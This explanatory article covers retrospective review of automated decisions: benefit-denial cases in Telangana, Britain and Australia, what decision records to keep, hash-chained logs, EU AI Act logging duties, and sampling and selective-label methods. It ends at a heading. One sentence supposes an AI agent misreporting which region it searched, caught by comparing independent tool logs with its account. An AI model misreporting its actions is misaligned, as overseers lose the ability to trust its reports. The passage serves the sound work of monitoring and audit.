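# Reviewing automated decisions after the fact, and how system complexity affects the analysis

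## What is a retrospective review of automated decisions, and who carries one out?

A retrospective review of automated decisions examines decisions that software has already made to establish whether they were right, what caused them and what to correct. An automated decision is a decision about a person, or an action in the world, that software makes or largely determines without a human deciding it afresh. Examples include stopping a benefit payment and braking a driverless car. The organisation that runs the software, its operator, may carry out the review itself, but auditors, researchers, journalists and people affected by the decisions also carry out reviews.

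In 2021 officials in the Indian state of Telangana refused Bismillah Bee a card for subsidised food because their computer system listed her family as owning a car. The family lived in a slum in Hyderabad, and her husband pulled a rickshaw. The Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024) traces the refusal to Samagra Vedika, software that builds a profile of each resident from up to 30 government databases. It had matched her husband, Syed Ali, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence, but they accepted its output. Bee says nobody came to the house to check.

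A reviewer can ask whether this refusal was right, how often and for whom the system goes wrong, and what caused the error. Bee, with help from a non-profit, traced the car's registration number to its real owner, which showed that her family did not own it. But disproving the stated reason for a decision does not always reverse the decision. The officials conceded the mistake, then refused her again, saying the family earned too much, which the reporters found was also wrong.

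A court-ordered recheck provided evidence of how often such refusals were wrong. The News Minute reported that in April 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered field checks of all the cancelled cards, about 1.9 million. By July the state had received 491,899 applications for a recheck, processed 205,734 and approved 15,471, or 7.5 percent of those processed. The government had earlier put wrong matches of vehicles and houses at under five percent. The two figures measure different things, and the court-ordered one is rough because it leaves out everyone who did not apply, and an approval does not prove that the software caused the original refusal. The totals also do not show which groups lost most.

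The error began because names and addresses vary so much between databases that the software has to accept close matches. The rule that car owners do not qualify was then applied as written, but to the wrong man. Office practice let the error through to the final outcome.

### How it differs from other checks

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families. Its recent search for claimants who had moved abroad went through almost every kind of check, so it is a useful example of how they differ. The National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) gives the history.

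HMRC piloted the scheme in 2024, before launch. The Home Office matched travel records against a sample of 200,000 claimants, and HMRC judged that 61 percent of the resulting 3,656 enquiries concerned ineligible people. Before opening any enquiry, experienced staff had checked payroll records for signs that the claimant still had a job in Britain, which removed 12 percent of the matches. HMRC dropped this check when it expanded the scheme in August 2025, because it had to use temporary staff who could not do it. The pilot's good results therefore came from a process that HMRC no longer ran, whereas a retrospective review examines the process that actually produced the decisions.

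Live monitoring tracks figures the operator chose in advance. HMRC, for example, counted matches, suspected frauds and losses prevented. In the expanded scheme, the Home Office match unintentionally reached back five years instead of the 12 months used in the pilot. The share of claimants who matched stayed about the same, so the change did not show up in these figures, and HMRC discovered it only after the rollout had begun.

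An individual appeal concerns one person's outcome and starts only if that person asks, so appeals can miss many affected people. According to a letter to Parliament from HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks (2026), some 14,400 of about 23,700 closed cases turned out to concern eligible families, but HMRC had received only about 300 formal requests for reconsideration by the end of April. HMRC had suspended payments as soon as it opened each enquiry, so most of the harm fell on people who had no final refusal to appeal against. The National Audit Office, by contrast, did not examine individual claims. It could conclude that HMRC had suspended more eligible claimants than necessary, but it could not tell any one family whether its own suspension was justified.

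A regulator's inspection may cover the same past decisions and use the same methods as other reviews, but it is backed by legal powers. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum's *Auditing algorithms* (2022), a paper by four British regulators, notes that the competition authority can demand data and code from businesses and compel individuals to attend interviews. Some of the regulators' audits have led to enforcement action. Other reviewers usually cannot compel evidence or impose penalties, so they depend on the decision records (the stored inputs, system version, output and human actions) that the operator kept and is willing to show them.

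They can choose their own question and standard, but according to the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, an audit without commonly agreed standards can offer only advice, not assurance. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows why. The news organisation ProPublica examined people whom the tool had wrongly rated as likely reoffenders and found racial disparities that disadvantaged Black defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to the same likelihood of reoffending in each group. Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that analysts can reach conflicting conclusions from the same data when nobody has fixed the criterion.

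### Who reviews, and for what purpose

The usual labels for reviewers are of limited help because papers use them differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a firm that the operator hires an "external" auditor. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, class such a firm as "internal" because it has a contract with the operator. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) says that scrutiny by journalists, academics and non-profits does not conventionally count as auditing. A reader learns more from knowing who did the work, who paid for it and what they wanted from it.

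The operator's own staff usually want to repair a process or limit liability, and they have the most access. HMRC's internal auditors reported in December 2025 that no single senior official had been responsible for the Child Benefit scheme, and that staff at too low a level had made key decisions, including the decision to remove the payroll check. Such internal findings rarely reach the public, but the National Audit Office published these.

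An outside firm provides extra staff and some independence, though the client helps to set the task. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) covers the largely automated system that suspends, reduces or cancels the payments of Australian jobseekers who miss appointments or other obligations. The firm agreed the scope with the department that runs the system, described its work as advisory and gave no opinion under auditing standards. Deloitte (2025) later apologised to the department for the quality of the accompanying report and admitted that it had not followed appropriate review processes. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* warns that weak audits, by the operator or by a firm it hires, can make a bad system look respectable. An audit paid for by the operator can still be critical, however. The same paper describes a civil rights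 audit commissioned by Facebook that harshly criticised the company, but whose weakness was that nothing obliged Facebook to act on it.

Public auditors, ombudsmen and commissions of inquiry hold government bodies to account. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) examined the same Australian system and concluded that the agencies had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 jobseekers. The ombudsman made seven recommendations but did not impose a fine.

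Researchers mostly want to learn how systems behave and to publish their findings. Birhane and colleagues collected 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and found that their practical effect was often unclear, at least at first. Among the studies of particular products, models or algorithms, some form of the word "bias" appeared in 32.5 percent of abstracts and "accountability" in only 14 percent.

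Journalists look for harm that the public should know about, and they often find it before official reviewers do. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* recounts how that outlet and the Guardian exposed the faulty travel data before the National Audit Office began its work. Its figure of more than 17,000 wrongly suspended families is higher than HMRC's later count of 14,400, and early counts like this deserve some caution. Non-profit groups do similar work. Amnesty International announced a technical explainer of Samagra Vedika in *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024), after the press reports, and its *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit* (2025) offers guidance to anyone investigating a public-sector system.

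People affected by automated decisions, and their lawyers, review them to seek a remedy. In South Africa, a think tank and a civil society movement challenged the automated vetting of claims for a relief grant that the government introduced in 2020. The High Court found the vetting system unconstitutional and invalid. The government has appealed, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). Litigants also use other reviewers' work. Representatives of the excluded Telangana families plan to use the press investigation as evidence of harm, according to the Pulitzer Center.

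### The 2020 division of audits and assessments

The most common terms, "algorithm audit" and "algorithmic impact assessment", are both ambiguous. *Examining the Black Box*, published in 2020 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, with the charity DataKind UK, distinguishes two meanings of each.

| Approach | Aim | When | Usual reviewer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias audit | Test a system for one kind of bias | After deployment | Researchers, journalists, data scientists | *Gender Shades*, a study of face-classification software |
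| Regulatory inspection | Check compliance with rules or norms | After deployment, sometimes continuing | Regulators, audit and compliance professionals | Draft audit framework of the UK data protection regulator |
| Algorithmic risk assessment | Foresee possible effects on society | Before deployment, sometimes continuing | Those who build or commission the system | Canadian government questionnaire |
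| Algorithmic impact evaluation | Assess effects on a population | After deployment | Researchers, policymakers | Stanford study of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |

Retrospective review overlaps with several of the categories in this table. An impact evaluation is retrospective. The Stanford researchers, for example, compared outcomes for children before and after the county began using its tool. But such an evaluation measures the effect of a whole policy and need not establish whether any particular decision was right. Some bias audits also qualify, such as ProPublica's work on COMPAS, which examined scores already given to real defendants. *Gender Shades* does not strictly qualify, because its researchers ran test photographs through the software and recorded the results. A regulatory inspection can also examine past decisions, and the regulator has compulsory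 powers. A risk assessment is not a retrospective review, but its paperwork may later become evidence. HMRC's own equality assessment, for example, had predicted only a small administrative burden for eligible claimants.

None of the four approaches is mainly meant to reconstruct a single decision, such as Bee's refusal. The later scheme in *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) has five types of audit, including a separate one for research and civil society audits, but it too classifies audits of systems rather than reviews of single decisions.

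### The systems under review

A rule-based system is software whose decision logic people wrote down explicitly. The Australian framework is mostly rule-based. For example, a jobseeker enters a "penalty zone" after collecting five demerit points within six active months if two reviews have found them capable of meeting the requirements. In a learned model, a computer has fitted the decision logic to past data. The model's inputs, such as income or age, are called features. The output is often a score, such as an estimate of how likely a claim is to be false, and the operator sets a threshold above which the claim triggers some action. Lowering the threshold in a fraud check catches more false claims but also stops more honest ones.

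Many systems combine machine learning with written rules. Samagra Vedika, for example, uses machine learning to decide whether two records belong to the same person, and written rules to decide whether that person qualifies.

A language model produces text, which it learns to do from very large amounts of text. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools that act on other systems, such as a web browser or a payment service. Because the task takes many steps, there may be no single moment of decision to examine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring agents, would have investigators reconstruct the agent's tool calls and branching decisions along with the harmful output, and ideally its chain of thought, the reasoning text the model writes before it answers or acts.

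### Five sources of complexity

System complexity, for a reviewer, is whatever makes a decision hard to trace. It has five main sources:

- **Size of the logic.** A caseworker can read through a small decision tree that sets the length of a benefit, but nobody can read a face-recognition network in that way.
- **Interacting inputs.** A flight out of Northern Ireland suggested emigration to HMRC only when no return flight followed, and some families had come home through the Republic and across the land border.
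- **Randomness.** A language model commonly picks each next piece of text by a weighted draw, so the same claim file can produce two different answers.
- **Change over time.** An Australian law of 2022 gave officials a discretion over whether to cancel payments, and the software went on cancelling them automatically.
- **Number of components and people.** Penalties for Australian jobseekers depend on legislation, departmental guidelines, reports from outside employment providers and an IT system, and an error can begin in any of them.

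A system can be simple in one respect and troublesome in another. The Australian cancellation rule was short and explicit, but both agencies' quality checks missed its mismatch with the new law, and the department did not pause the cancellations until July 2024.

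## What records must survive for a past decision to be reviewed?

To judge one of those Australian cancellations, a reviewer has to know which version of the software was running that day, what the law then required and whether any official considered the case. Nobody can recover this from the current software. Such records may be missing because the people who commission and run a system do not think to write down what they did, perhaps not realising that it will matter. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) calls this unwitting opacity.

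### Records of the whole process

Cobbe and colleagues propose that operators make their systems "reviewable" by keeping records whenever the software processes data or a person makes a decision about the system, from the first plan to buy the system to the consequences for the people concerned. The idea comes from English administrative law, under which courts review the decisions of public bodies. Courts check whether the decision-maker considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, relied on accurate facts, and did not simply hand the decision to someone else. They mostly do not judge whether the outcome was right.

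The framework has four stages. Commissioning covers the purchase, the definition of the problem and any impact assessment, and its records include contracts, minutes and a statement of what the system was for. During model building, developers should record where the data came from, which proxies they chose for things they could not measure, and what they tested. Records from the decision-making stage cover staff instructions, the system's inputs and outputs, what officials actually did, and what happened to the person afterwards. The last stage, investigation, produces records of audits, the repairs that followed and who saw the evidence.

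HMRC's Child Benefit scheme shows why a reviewer needs more than the case file. One family's file might record an outbound flight with no return and a suspended payment. It would not show that managers had removed the payroll check, because that was a decision about the process and the evidence of it is in other records.

An explanation of the model alone has the same weakness. In Bismillah Bee's case, the error lay in the earlier match, so even a perfect explanation of the rule about car owners would not have located it. An explanation of the matching step would also not establish whether an official visited the house. Cobbe and colleagues add that a reviewer often does not need to know how the model works internally. For example, the reviewer can investigate whether irrelevant facts influenced a decision by examining the inputs the designers selected, the training data they used and the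 data staff entered for the case.

Cobbe and colleagues argue this from legal experience and did not test it on a working system. They also leave it to each operator to choose records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whoever will use them. They warn that manuals and specifications are poor evidence of what happened, because daily practice drifts away from them. They also warn that incomplete records can mislead. If an operator logs the model in detail but records little about what its staff did, a reviewer is likely to find the fault in the model.

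### A record for one refused claim

The table shows a decision record for an invented claim modelled on Bee's. A learned model first matches the claimant's household to a vehicle register, and a written rule then excludes car owners.

| Field | Entry for this claim | What a reviewer cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as they stood that day | Husband's name and address; one car attached to him | Whether the refusal was right on the facts the software had |
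| Source of each input | Vehicle register, copy of 1 March | Whether the error began with the claimant, the register or the match |
| Software and rule version | Eligibility rules 4.2, in force from 1 January | Whether the software applied the current law |
| Model version | Matching model 2.3 | Which other claims the same model may have got wrong |
| Score and threshold | 0.91, against a threshold of 0.85 | Whether this was a close call |
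| Output | "Vehicle owner: refuse" | What the software contributed and what the official did |
| What the human saw and did | Summary screen without the register entry; confirmed after 20 seconds | Whether anyone considered the case afresh |
| Notice sent | Letter of 15 March, giving car ownership as the reason | Whether the claimant could contest the real reason |

Every entry also needs a time and a shared case number, or nobody can join the pieces together.

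The inputs are easy to lose because many databases overwrite old values with new ones. Suppose a clerk corrects an owner's name in the vehicle register in April. A reviewer who checks the register in May finds no car under the old name, and cannot tell whether the register was wrong in March or the software misread it.

A threshold of 0.92 would have prevented this claimant's refusal. If the score and threshold are recorded for every claim, a reviewer can also count how many refusals rested on matches between 0.85 and 0.92 and check a sample of them.

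The record of the officer's decision must include what the officer saw on the screen. "Confirmed by officer 17" does not establish that the officer exercised any judgment, and an officer who saw only the words "vehicle owner" could not have noticed that the names differed. The notice sent to the claimant must also be kept. If it had given the household's income as the reason for the refusal, she would have spent her appeal disproving something that had not caused it.

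### How the record grows with the system

For a rule-based system, the main additional record to keep is a dated copy of the rules. The whole program is often small enough to keep, and a reviewer can compare it with the law in force on the same date. In the Australian cancellations, a reviewer making that comparison would have found that the program did not match the law.

To review a learned model's decision, a reviewer needs the model's weights, which are the numbers that training fitted to past data, and its feature code, the program that turns raw data into the model's inputs. Suppose that one feature is average income over three months. If a developer changes how the code treats a month with no payslip, the same weights and payslips can produce a different score. The reviewer also needs a snapshot of the training data to investigate how the model got its weights. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*,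 a guide for engineers, recommends identifiers for datasets and training runs, so that a reviewer can trace a logged output back to the model's training data.

An agent's record has to cover a sequence of actions. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026) describes such a record for an agent that diagnoses database faults at a cloud-computing company. An opening file holds the event that started the run; the versions of the agent, model and prompt (the agent's written instructions); the agent's permissions and who granted them; and the documents it retrieved. Other files hold each version of its plan, every step, and the final verdict with the evidence for it.

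If an agent had handled the refused claim, the operator would likewise have to keep the full prompt, the passages of guidance that the agent retrieved, and each query to the vehicle register with its reply. The replies are needed because the same query may return something different a week later. The operator would also need the sampling settings, which control how random the model's output is. Many operators rent their language model from a supplier, so they can record the model's version name but cannot store its weights. This material also determines whether anyone can run the decision again.

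### A test with six questions

Chernov (2026), in *Brain API*, tried to measure how much a fuller record helps in Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines. There, an admission controller checks a proposed deployment against rules, admits or rejects it, and writes a log entry. Chernov compared that log with a "decision artifact" from a prototype that chooses among several options. The artifact lists the options, whether each passed the rules, why any failed, and why the prototype chose the one it did.

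Chernov posed six questions that an auditor might ask later and tried to answer them from the log alone and from the artifact alone. Either record was enough to establish whether the system had admitted the request and the reasons for any rejections. Chernov could answer the other four questions only from the artifact, which showed the option the system chose, the others it considered and whether a compliant alternative was available, and contained enough information to derive the choice again.

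The test covered only ten decisions, all about deploying software, and Chernov both wrote the questions and built the prototype. The result also follows largely from the design, since an admission controller receives one proposal at a time and has no alternatives to log.

The artifact is also an incomplete record, despite its full marks. Chernov's printed example contains no snapshot of the circumstances at the time, and the rule's version appears only inside an error message. Chernov derived all ten choices again by taking the recorded rule results as given and picking the top-ranked option that had passed. The same procedure would reproduce a wrong refusal without revealing the error. Still, the idea of recording rejected alternatives applies to the refused claim, where the record could include the other car owners the model considered and their scores.

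### When the log itself is wrong

In the November 2008 general election, Humboldt County, California, left 197 ballots out of its official results. The county counted votes with software from Diebold Election Systems, later renamed Premier Election Solutions. *Report finds fault with Premier election system* (Zambon, 2009) summarises the investigation by Debra Bowen, California's secretary of state. Errors in the software let operators delete ballots without warning and manipulate the audit logs, and Bowen's report concluded that either error should have kept the system from being certified.

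The log did not record the deletion of a batch of ballots, so a reviewer who trusted it would have found nothing wrong. But the county still had the paper ballots, and volunteers in a local transparency project scanned and counted them separately. Their total differed from the official one, and the county corrected its results. According to California Secretary of State Bowen, two other counties used the same software in that election without similar problems. She announced a plan to examine the audit logs of other voting systems.

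One of the two weaknesses, a log that people can alter afterwards, has a well-known technical remedy called a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short string, its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function nobody can find a different text that gives it too. The chain works as follows:

1. The operator fixes a starting value, *h₀*.
2. When the first record, *r₁*, arrives, the software joins it to *h₀* and computes the fingerprint of the two together, *h₁* = *H*(*h₀*, *r₁*).
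3. For every later record it computes *hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ₋₁*, *rᵢ*), so each fingerprint depends on all the records before it.
4. At regular intervals the operator sends the latest fingerprint to someone it does not control, such as an outside auditor.
5. A reviewer later recomputes the chain from *h₀* and compares the result with the fingerprint that the outsider holds.

In a toy version, each record is a number, and *H* multiplies the previous fingerprint by three, adds the record and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, the records 41, 17 and 62 give the fingerprints 41, 40 and 82. If someone changes the 17 to 18, the last fingerprint becomes 85 instead of 82, and the reviewer sees that something has changed. A forger could also change the 62 to 59, which would bring the last fingerprint back to 82. With a real hash function, such as SHA-256, the forger has no practical way to find a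 compensating change.

Without the fourth step, an operator can alter a record, recompute every later fingerprint and present a chain that looks intact. Entries made since the last deposit can still be altered this way.

A hash chain can expose tampering with a log, but it cannot supply an entry the software never made or detect one that was false when written. In Humboldt County, the log had no entry for the deleted ballots, so a hash chain would not have filled that gap. A second record that did not depend on the counting software did help. Vispute and Kadam build a comparable record for agents. Separate programs capture the agent's tool calls, commands and file changes, and store them where the agent can read them but not change them. A script then compares these logs with the agent's own account. It would catch an agent that reports searching the Montreal region when its query named Ashburn.

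### Cost, privacy and excess

Storage is a weak reason not to keep the basic record. Ten kilobytes per record is a generous allowance for the fields in the table, and at that size, records for all 6.9 million families on Child Benefit would take up 69 gigabytes, about as much as a phone can hold. Weights, code and rules add less than one might expect, because one stored copy covers every decision made with that version.

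An agent's records can take up a lot of storage if the framework saves the entire history again at every step, as some do. If each step adds one unit of data, a run of 100 steps then takes 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 units, compared with 100 if the framework stores each step only once. Vispute and Kadam report that their structured record takes much less space than repeated saving, though they call their storage analysis preliminary.

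Privacy is the more serious objection. The record of the refused claim combines details of a household's address, property and dealings with the state, and the people in such records often have little power to object. Cobbe and colleagues warn that a leak could expose them, and that police or surveillance programmes may take an interest in the records. They recommend encryption, limits on access and a log of everyone who views the records.

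An operator can delete old records without breaking a hash chain if it puts only a fingerprint of each record in the chain and keeps the record itself elsewhere. It should mix a random number into each record before computing the fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider could guess the contents of a short record and check the guess against the fingerprint. After the operator deletes the record and its random number, the remaining fingerprint proves that a record existed without revealing its contents.

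Recording everything can also undermine the review. Cobbe and colleagues describe a "transparency paradox", in which reviewers understand less because an operator discloses too much or presents it awkwardly. Some operators may do this on purpose. This risk justifies leaving out duplicated system messages and personal data that played no part in the decision, but not a threshold or a rule version, which takes up only a few characters.

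### What law and standards require

The European Union's AI Act will require automatic logging for "high-risk" systems, including software that assesses eligibility for public benefits. Under *Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), these systems must be able to record events over their lifetime that help to identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The article does not specifically require a benefits system to log the threshold, the model version or what the official saw.

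These duties have not started. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its outputs, so the logging duty may not apply to a program that only executes written rules.

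Technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have drafted ISO/IEC 24970, which StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes as covering requirements and a common information model for logging events. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the ISO/IEC standard had reached its final draft, while a European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was still out for comment. The project entry *Artificial intelligence* from DIN, the German standards body, now gives the number as ISO/IEC 24970:2026, which suggests publication this year. A system built to a European harmonised standard counts as complying with the Act, but neither standard has that status yet. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems as published,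 and it concerns quality management.

How long operators must keep logs may matter as much as what the logs contain. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Organisations that use the systems have the same minimum. Reviews often come much later. The Australian ombudsman reported in 2025 on cancellations that had been inconsistent with a 2022 law, and the Pulitzer Center's account of Bee's refusal appeared about three years after it happened. An operator that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs of these decisions to show the ombudsman or the Pulitzer Center.

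## How do reviewers tell whether past decisions were wrong?

A reviewer who has the records still needs a standard for calling a decision wrong. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to a shopkeeper who missed a payment eleven months ago, because the bank's policy bars anyone who has missed one in the past year. The refusal was right under the policy in force that day. An experienced loan officer reading the file might notice that the missed payment was for four pounds, and grant the loan. If another bank then lends her the money and she repays it, the outcome also suggests the refusal was wrong. If the rule turns away many more reliable borrowers from one ethnic group than from another, the bank may be treating that group unfairly, although her file alone would not show it.

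Reviewers mostly judge past decisions by one of four standards: the law or policy in force, a fresh expert decision, the later outcome, or equal treatment of groups. The Australian cancellations were wrong under the law in force, whatever the jobseekers had done, but a reviewer who checks only for compliance cannot expose a bad policy. An expert who decides the case afresh can consider facts that the rule ignores, though experts disagree with one another. Outcomes do not depend on a reviewer's opinion of the file, but a sensible decision can still turn out badly. If a lender approves a hundred borrowers who each have a two percent risk of default, about two will default. Reviewers can detect unequal treatment only across many decisions, and analysts' measures of it can contradict each other.

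It is safer for reviewers to write down the standard for judging decisions before they see the results, because choosing it afterward lets them determine the verdict.

### Sampling and blind re-decision

Some operators recheck every case, as Michigan's unemployment agency did with its software's fraud findings. About 93 percent of those findings were overturned. Most reviewers have the resources to check only a sample. They first define the population to sample from, for example every decision that one version of the bank's software made between January and June. Complaints are a poor substitute for a sample because, like the Telangana recheck, they leave out everyone who did not come forward.

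The reviewer then draws cases at random, usually sampling refusals and approvals separately (stratifying by outcome). Otherwise, a sample from a system that approves nine in ten applicants would contain few refusals, which are often the most harmful decisions.

Next, qualified people decide the sampled cases again. They see the file as it stood at the time of the original decision, but not the software's decision or score, because people who know the first answer tend to move towards it. The reviewer then compares the two sets of decisions to estimate how often the software was wrong.

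If the reviewer samples 400 refusals and the second decision differs in 30 of them, the estimated error rate is 30/400, or 7.5 percent. Another 400 cases would have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures that variation, and here it is √(0.075 × 0.925 / 400), or about 0.013. The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 4.9 to 10.1 percent. Its width depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the size of the population, so a sample of 400 is about as precise for 1.9 million refusals as for 20,000. Halving the width takes four times as many cases.

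Finding no errors in a sample does not prove that there are none in the full set of decisions. If 1 percent of decisions were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have about a 5 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of containing no errors. A sample of 300 with no errors is therefore still consistent with an error rate of about 1 percent, which would mean 10,000 wrong decisions in a million.

Reviewers need to weight the results of a stratified sample by each group's share of all decisions. Suppose the software refused 10,000 applicants and approved 90,000, and the reviewer checked 200 of each and found 24 wrong refusals and 6 wrong approvals. That is again 30 errors in 400 decisions, but 7.5 percent overstates the overall error rate, because refusals were wrong more often and make up half the sample but only a tenth of all decisions. The weighted rate is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 3%, or 3.9 percent, with an interval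 of roughly 1.7 to 6.1 percent.

The second deciders make mistakes too. If the software is wrong in 3 percent of cases and they are independently wrong in 5 percent, they will disagree with it in about 7.7 percent of cases (0.03 × 0.95 + 0.97 × 0.05), and most of those disagreements will come from their own errors. A third person can settle the disputed cases, again without knowing which answer came from the software.

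Reviewers can follow this procedure without examining the software. Rechecking 400 refusals takes the same work whether a ten-line rule or a network with billions of weights produced them. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that bias audits likewise generally compare a system's inputs with its results, without examining the code. It adds that such an audit tests one hypothesis at a time, so finding no gender bias does not rule out other kinds of discrimination. Complexity does make some reviews harder. If an operator updates its model every week, reviewers have many versions to sample, and an agent's run may contain dozens of actions that could count as decisions. Finding out why the software got a particular case wrong is a separate task, for which reviewers may use explanation tools.

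### Hindsight bias

The second deciders should not know what happened afterwards either. People who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how foreseeable the ending was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. They also judge a decision more harshly if it ended badly. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care*, asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 cases that had harmed patients. The researchers wrote a second version of each case, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. When they changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, the share of ratings that called the same care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points.

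To blind the second deciders, the reviewer removes everything dated after the original decision from each file and keeps the outcomes in a separate table until all the new decisions are in. Any later information left in the file weakens the blinding. A hospital file, for instance, may contain a diagnosis that a doctor entered days later under an earlier date. The timing matters for sepsis, a severe reaction to infection, because doctors can be certain of it after the fact but often cannot tell while it is developing, as the researcher Karandeep Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

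### Outcomes that nobody observed

Reviewers who judge decisions by their outcomes face another difficulty. The table shows an invented year of lending.

| Bank's decision | Applicants | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted | 700 | 630 | 70 |
| Refused | 300 | Unknown | Unknown |

The reviewer can count 70 loans that went bad, but not the refused applicants who would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes this problem, where outcomes exist only for people who received a particular decision, and those people are not a random sample. Bail decisions have the same problem, since only defendants whom a judge releases can fail to return to court.

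In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to test software against its loan officers' past decisions. When the software would have refused a loan that an officer had granted, the company could use the repayment record to see who was right. It had no such record for loans that an officer had refused but the software would have granted.

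One remedy is to approve some cases regardless of their score and see how they turn out. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) used data from Kreditech, a German lender that had given 1,967 customers loans without scoring them. These customers defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of applicants accepted in the usual way. Kreditech normally accepted about 69 percent of applicants. If the unscored customers were typical of everyone who applied, those it refused would have defaulted roughly three times as often as those it accepted. The method costs the lender money, and a court could hardly justify releasing defendants at random for the sake of a review.

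When people make the decisions, a reviewer can use differences in how strict they are. Suppose a lenient officer grants 90 of 100 loan applications and a strict one grants 70. The reviewer takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, whose outcomes are all known, and removes the 20 that the software scored as riskiest. If fewer of the remaining 70 borrowers defaulted than of the strict officer's 70, the software chose better than the strict officer did. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this approach contraction. It assumes that both officers received similar applicants, as they would if cases were assigned at random. Software with a single threshold doesn't provide this comparison, but a reviewer may find one if the operator changed the threshold or introduced the system in one region before another.

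A third approach is to calculate the range in which the error rate must lie. If all 300 refused applicants in the table would have defaulted, the bank made 70 wrong decisions in 1,000. If all of them would have repaid, it made 370. This range of 7 to 37 percent requires no assumption about the refused applicants, but it is too wide to be much use. If the reviewer assumes that they would have defaulted at one to four times the rate of the accepted applicants, or 10 to 40 percent, then 180 to 270 of the refusals were wrong and the overall error rate is between 25 and 34 percent.

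Many of these "wrong" refusals might still have been prudent, since a lender can lose money on a group in which 40 percent default. D'Amour points out that lenders tend to bear the losses from bad loans, while applicants tend to bear those from mistaken refusals. A reviewer who adds the two kinds of error together is therefore judging whose losses count.

In *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) calculated ranges of this kind for personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. An analysis that ignored the gap suggested that a benchmark credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. The researchers then calculated how much applicants with and without loans would have to differ, beyond what their records showed, for that disparity to vanish. Readers can then judge whether a difference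 that large is plausible.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out when a reviewer can get a single estimate instead of a range. The recorded facts must account for which cases have outcomes, and every kind of case must have had some chance of getting one. People often break the first condition by basing decisions on things they don't record. A fully automated system usually meets it, because its decisions depend only on its inputs. But it breaks the second, because nobody below the threshold gets a loan and so none of those applicants has a repayment outcome.

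Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, avoided the gap by asking only whether one group of decisions was better than another. A judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, chose between cash bail and release on a signature for arrested people, and the researchers provided a risk assessment in a random selection of cases.

An invented example shows why this works. Each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each, *K*, would offend if the judge released them on a signature. Without the assessment, the judge releases 750 people, of whom 150 offend. The other 250 get cash bail, and they include *K* − 150 who would have offended and 400 − *K* who would not. With the assessment, the judge releases 740 people, of whom 145 offend, and gives cash bail to 405 − *K* who would not have offended. Adding the released people who offend to the people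 given cash bail who would not have offended gives 550 − *K* mistakes in both groups, so reviewers can tell that the assessment made no difference to the total without knowing *K*.

The real result was similar. Showing the judge the assessment did not significantly improve the accuracy of the decisions. Automatically following its recommendation would have done worse than the judge on missed court dates and new violent crime, and would have imposed more needless cash bail. The comparison assumes that the assessment affected people's behaviour only through the judge's decision. That assumption would be false if, for example, the judge's remarks about the assessment changed how people behaved.

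Some lenders instead guess how refused applicants would have behaved and retrain their models on the guesses. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that this brought only modest gains. Correcting the estimate of the model's accuracy was more useful. Profit rose by about eight percent when the lender used the corrected estimate to decide how many applicants to accept.

### The COMPAS dispute of 2016

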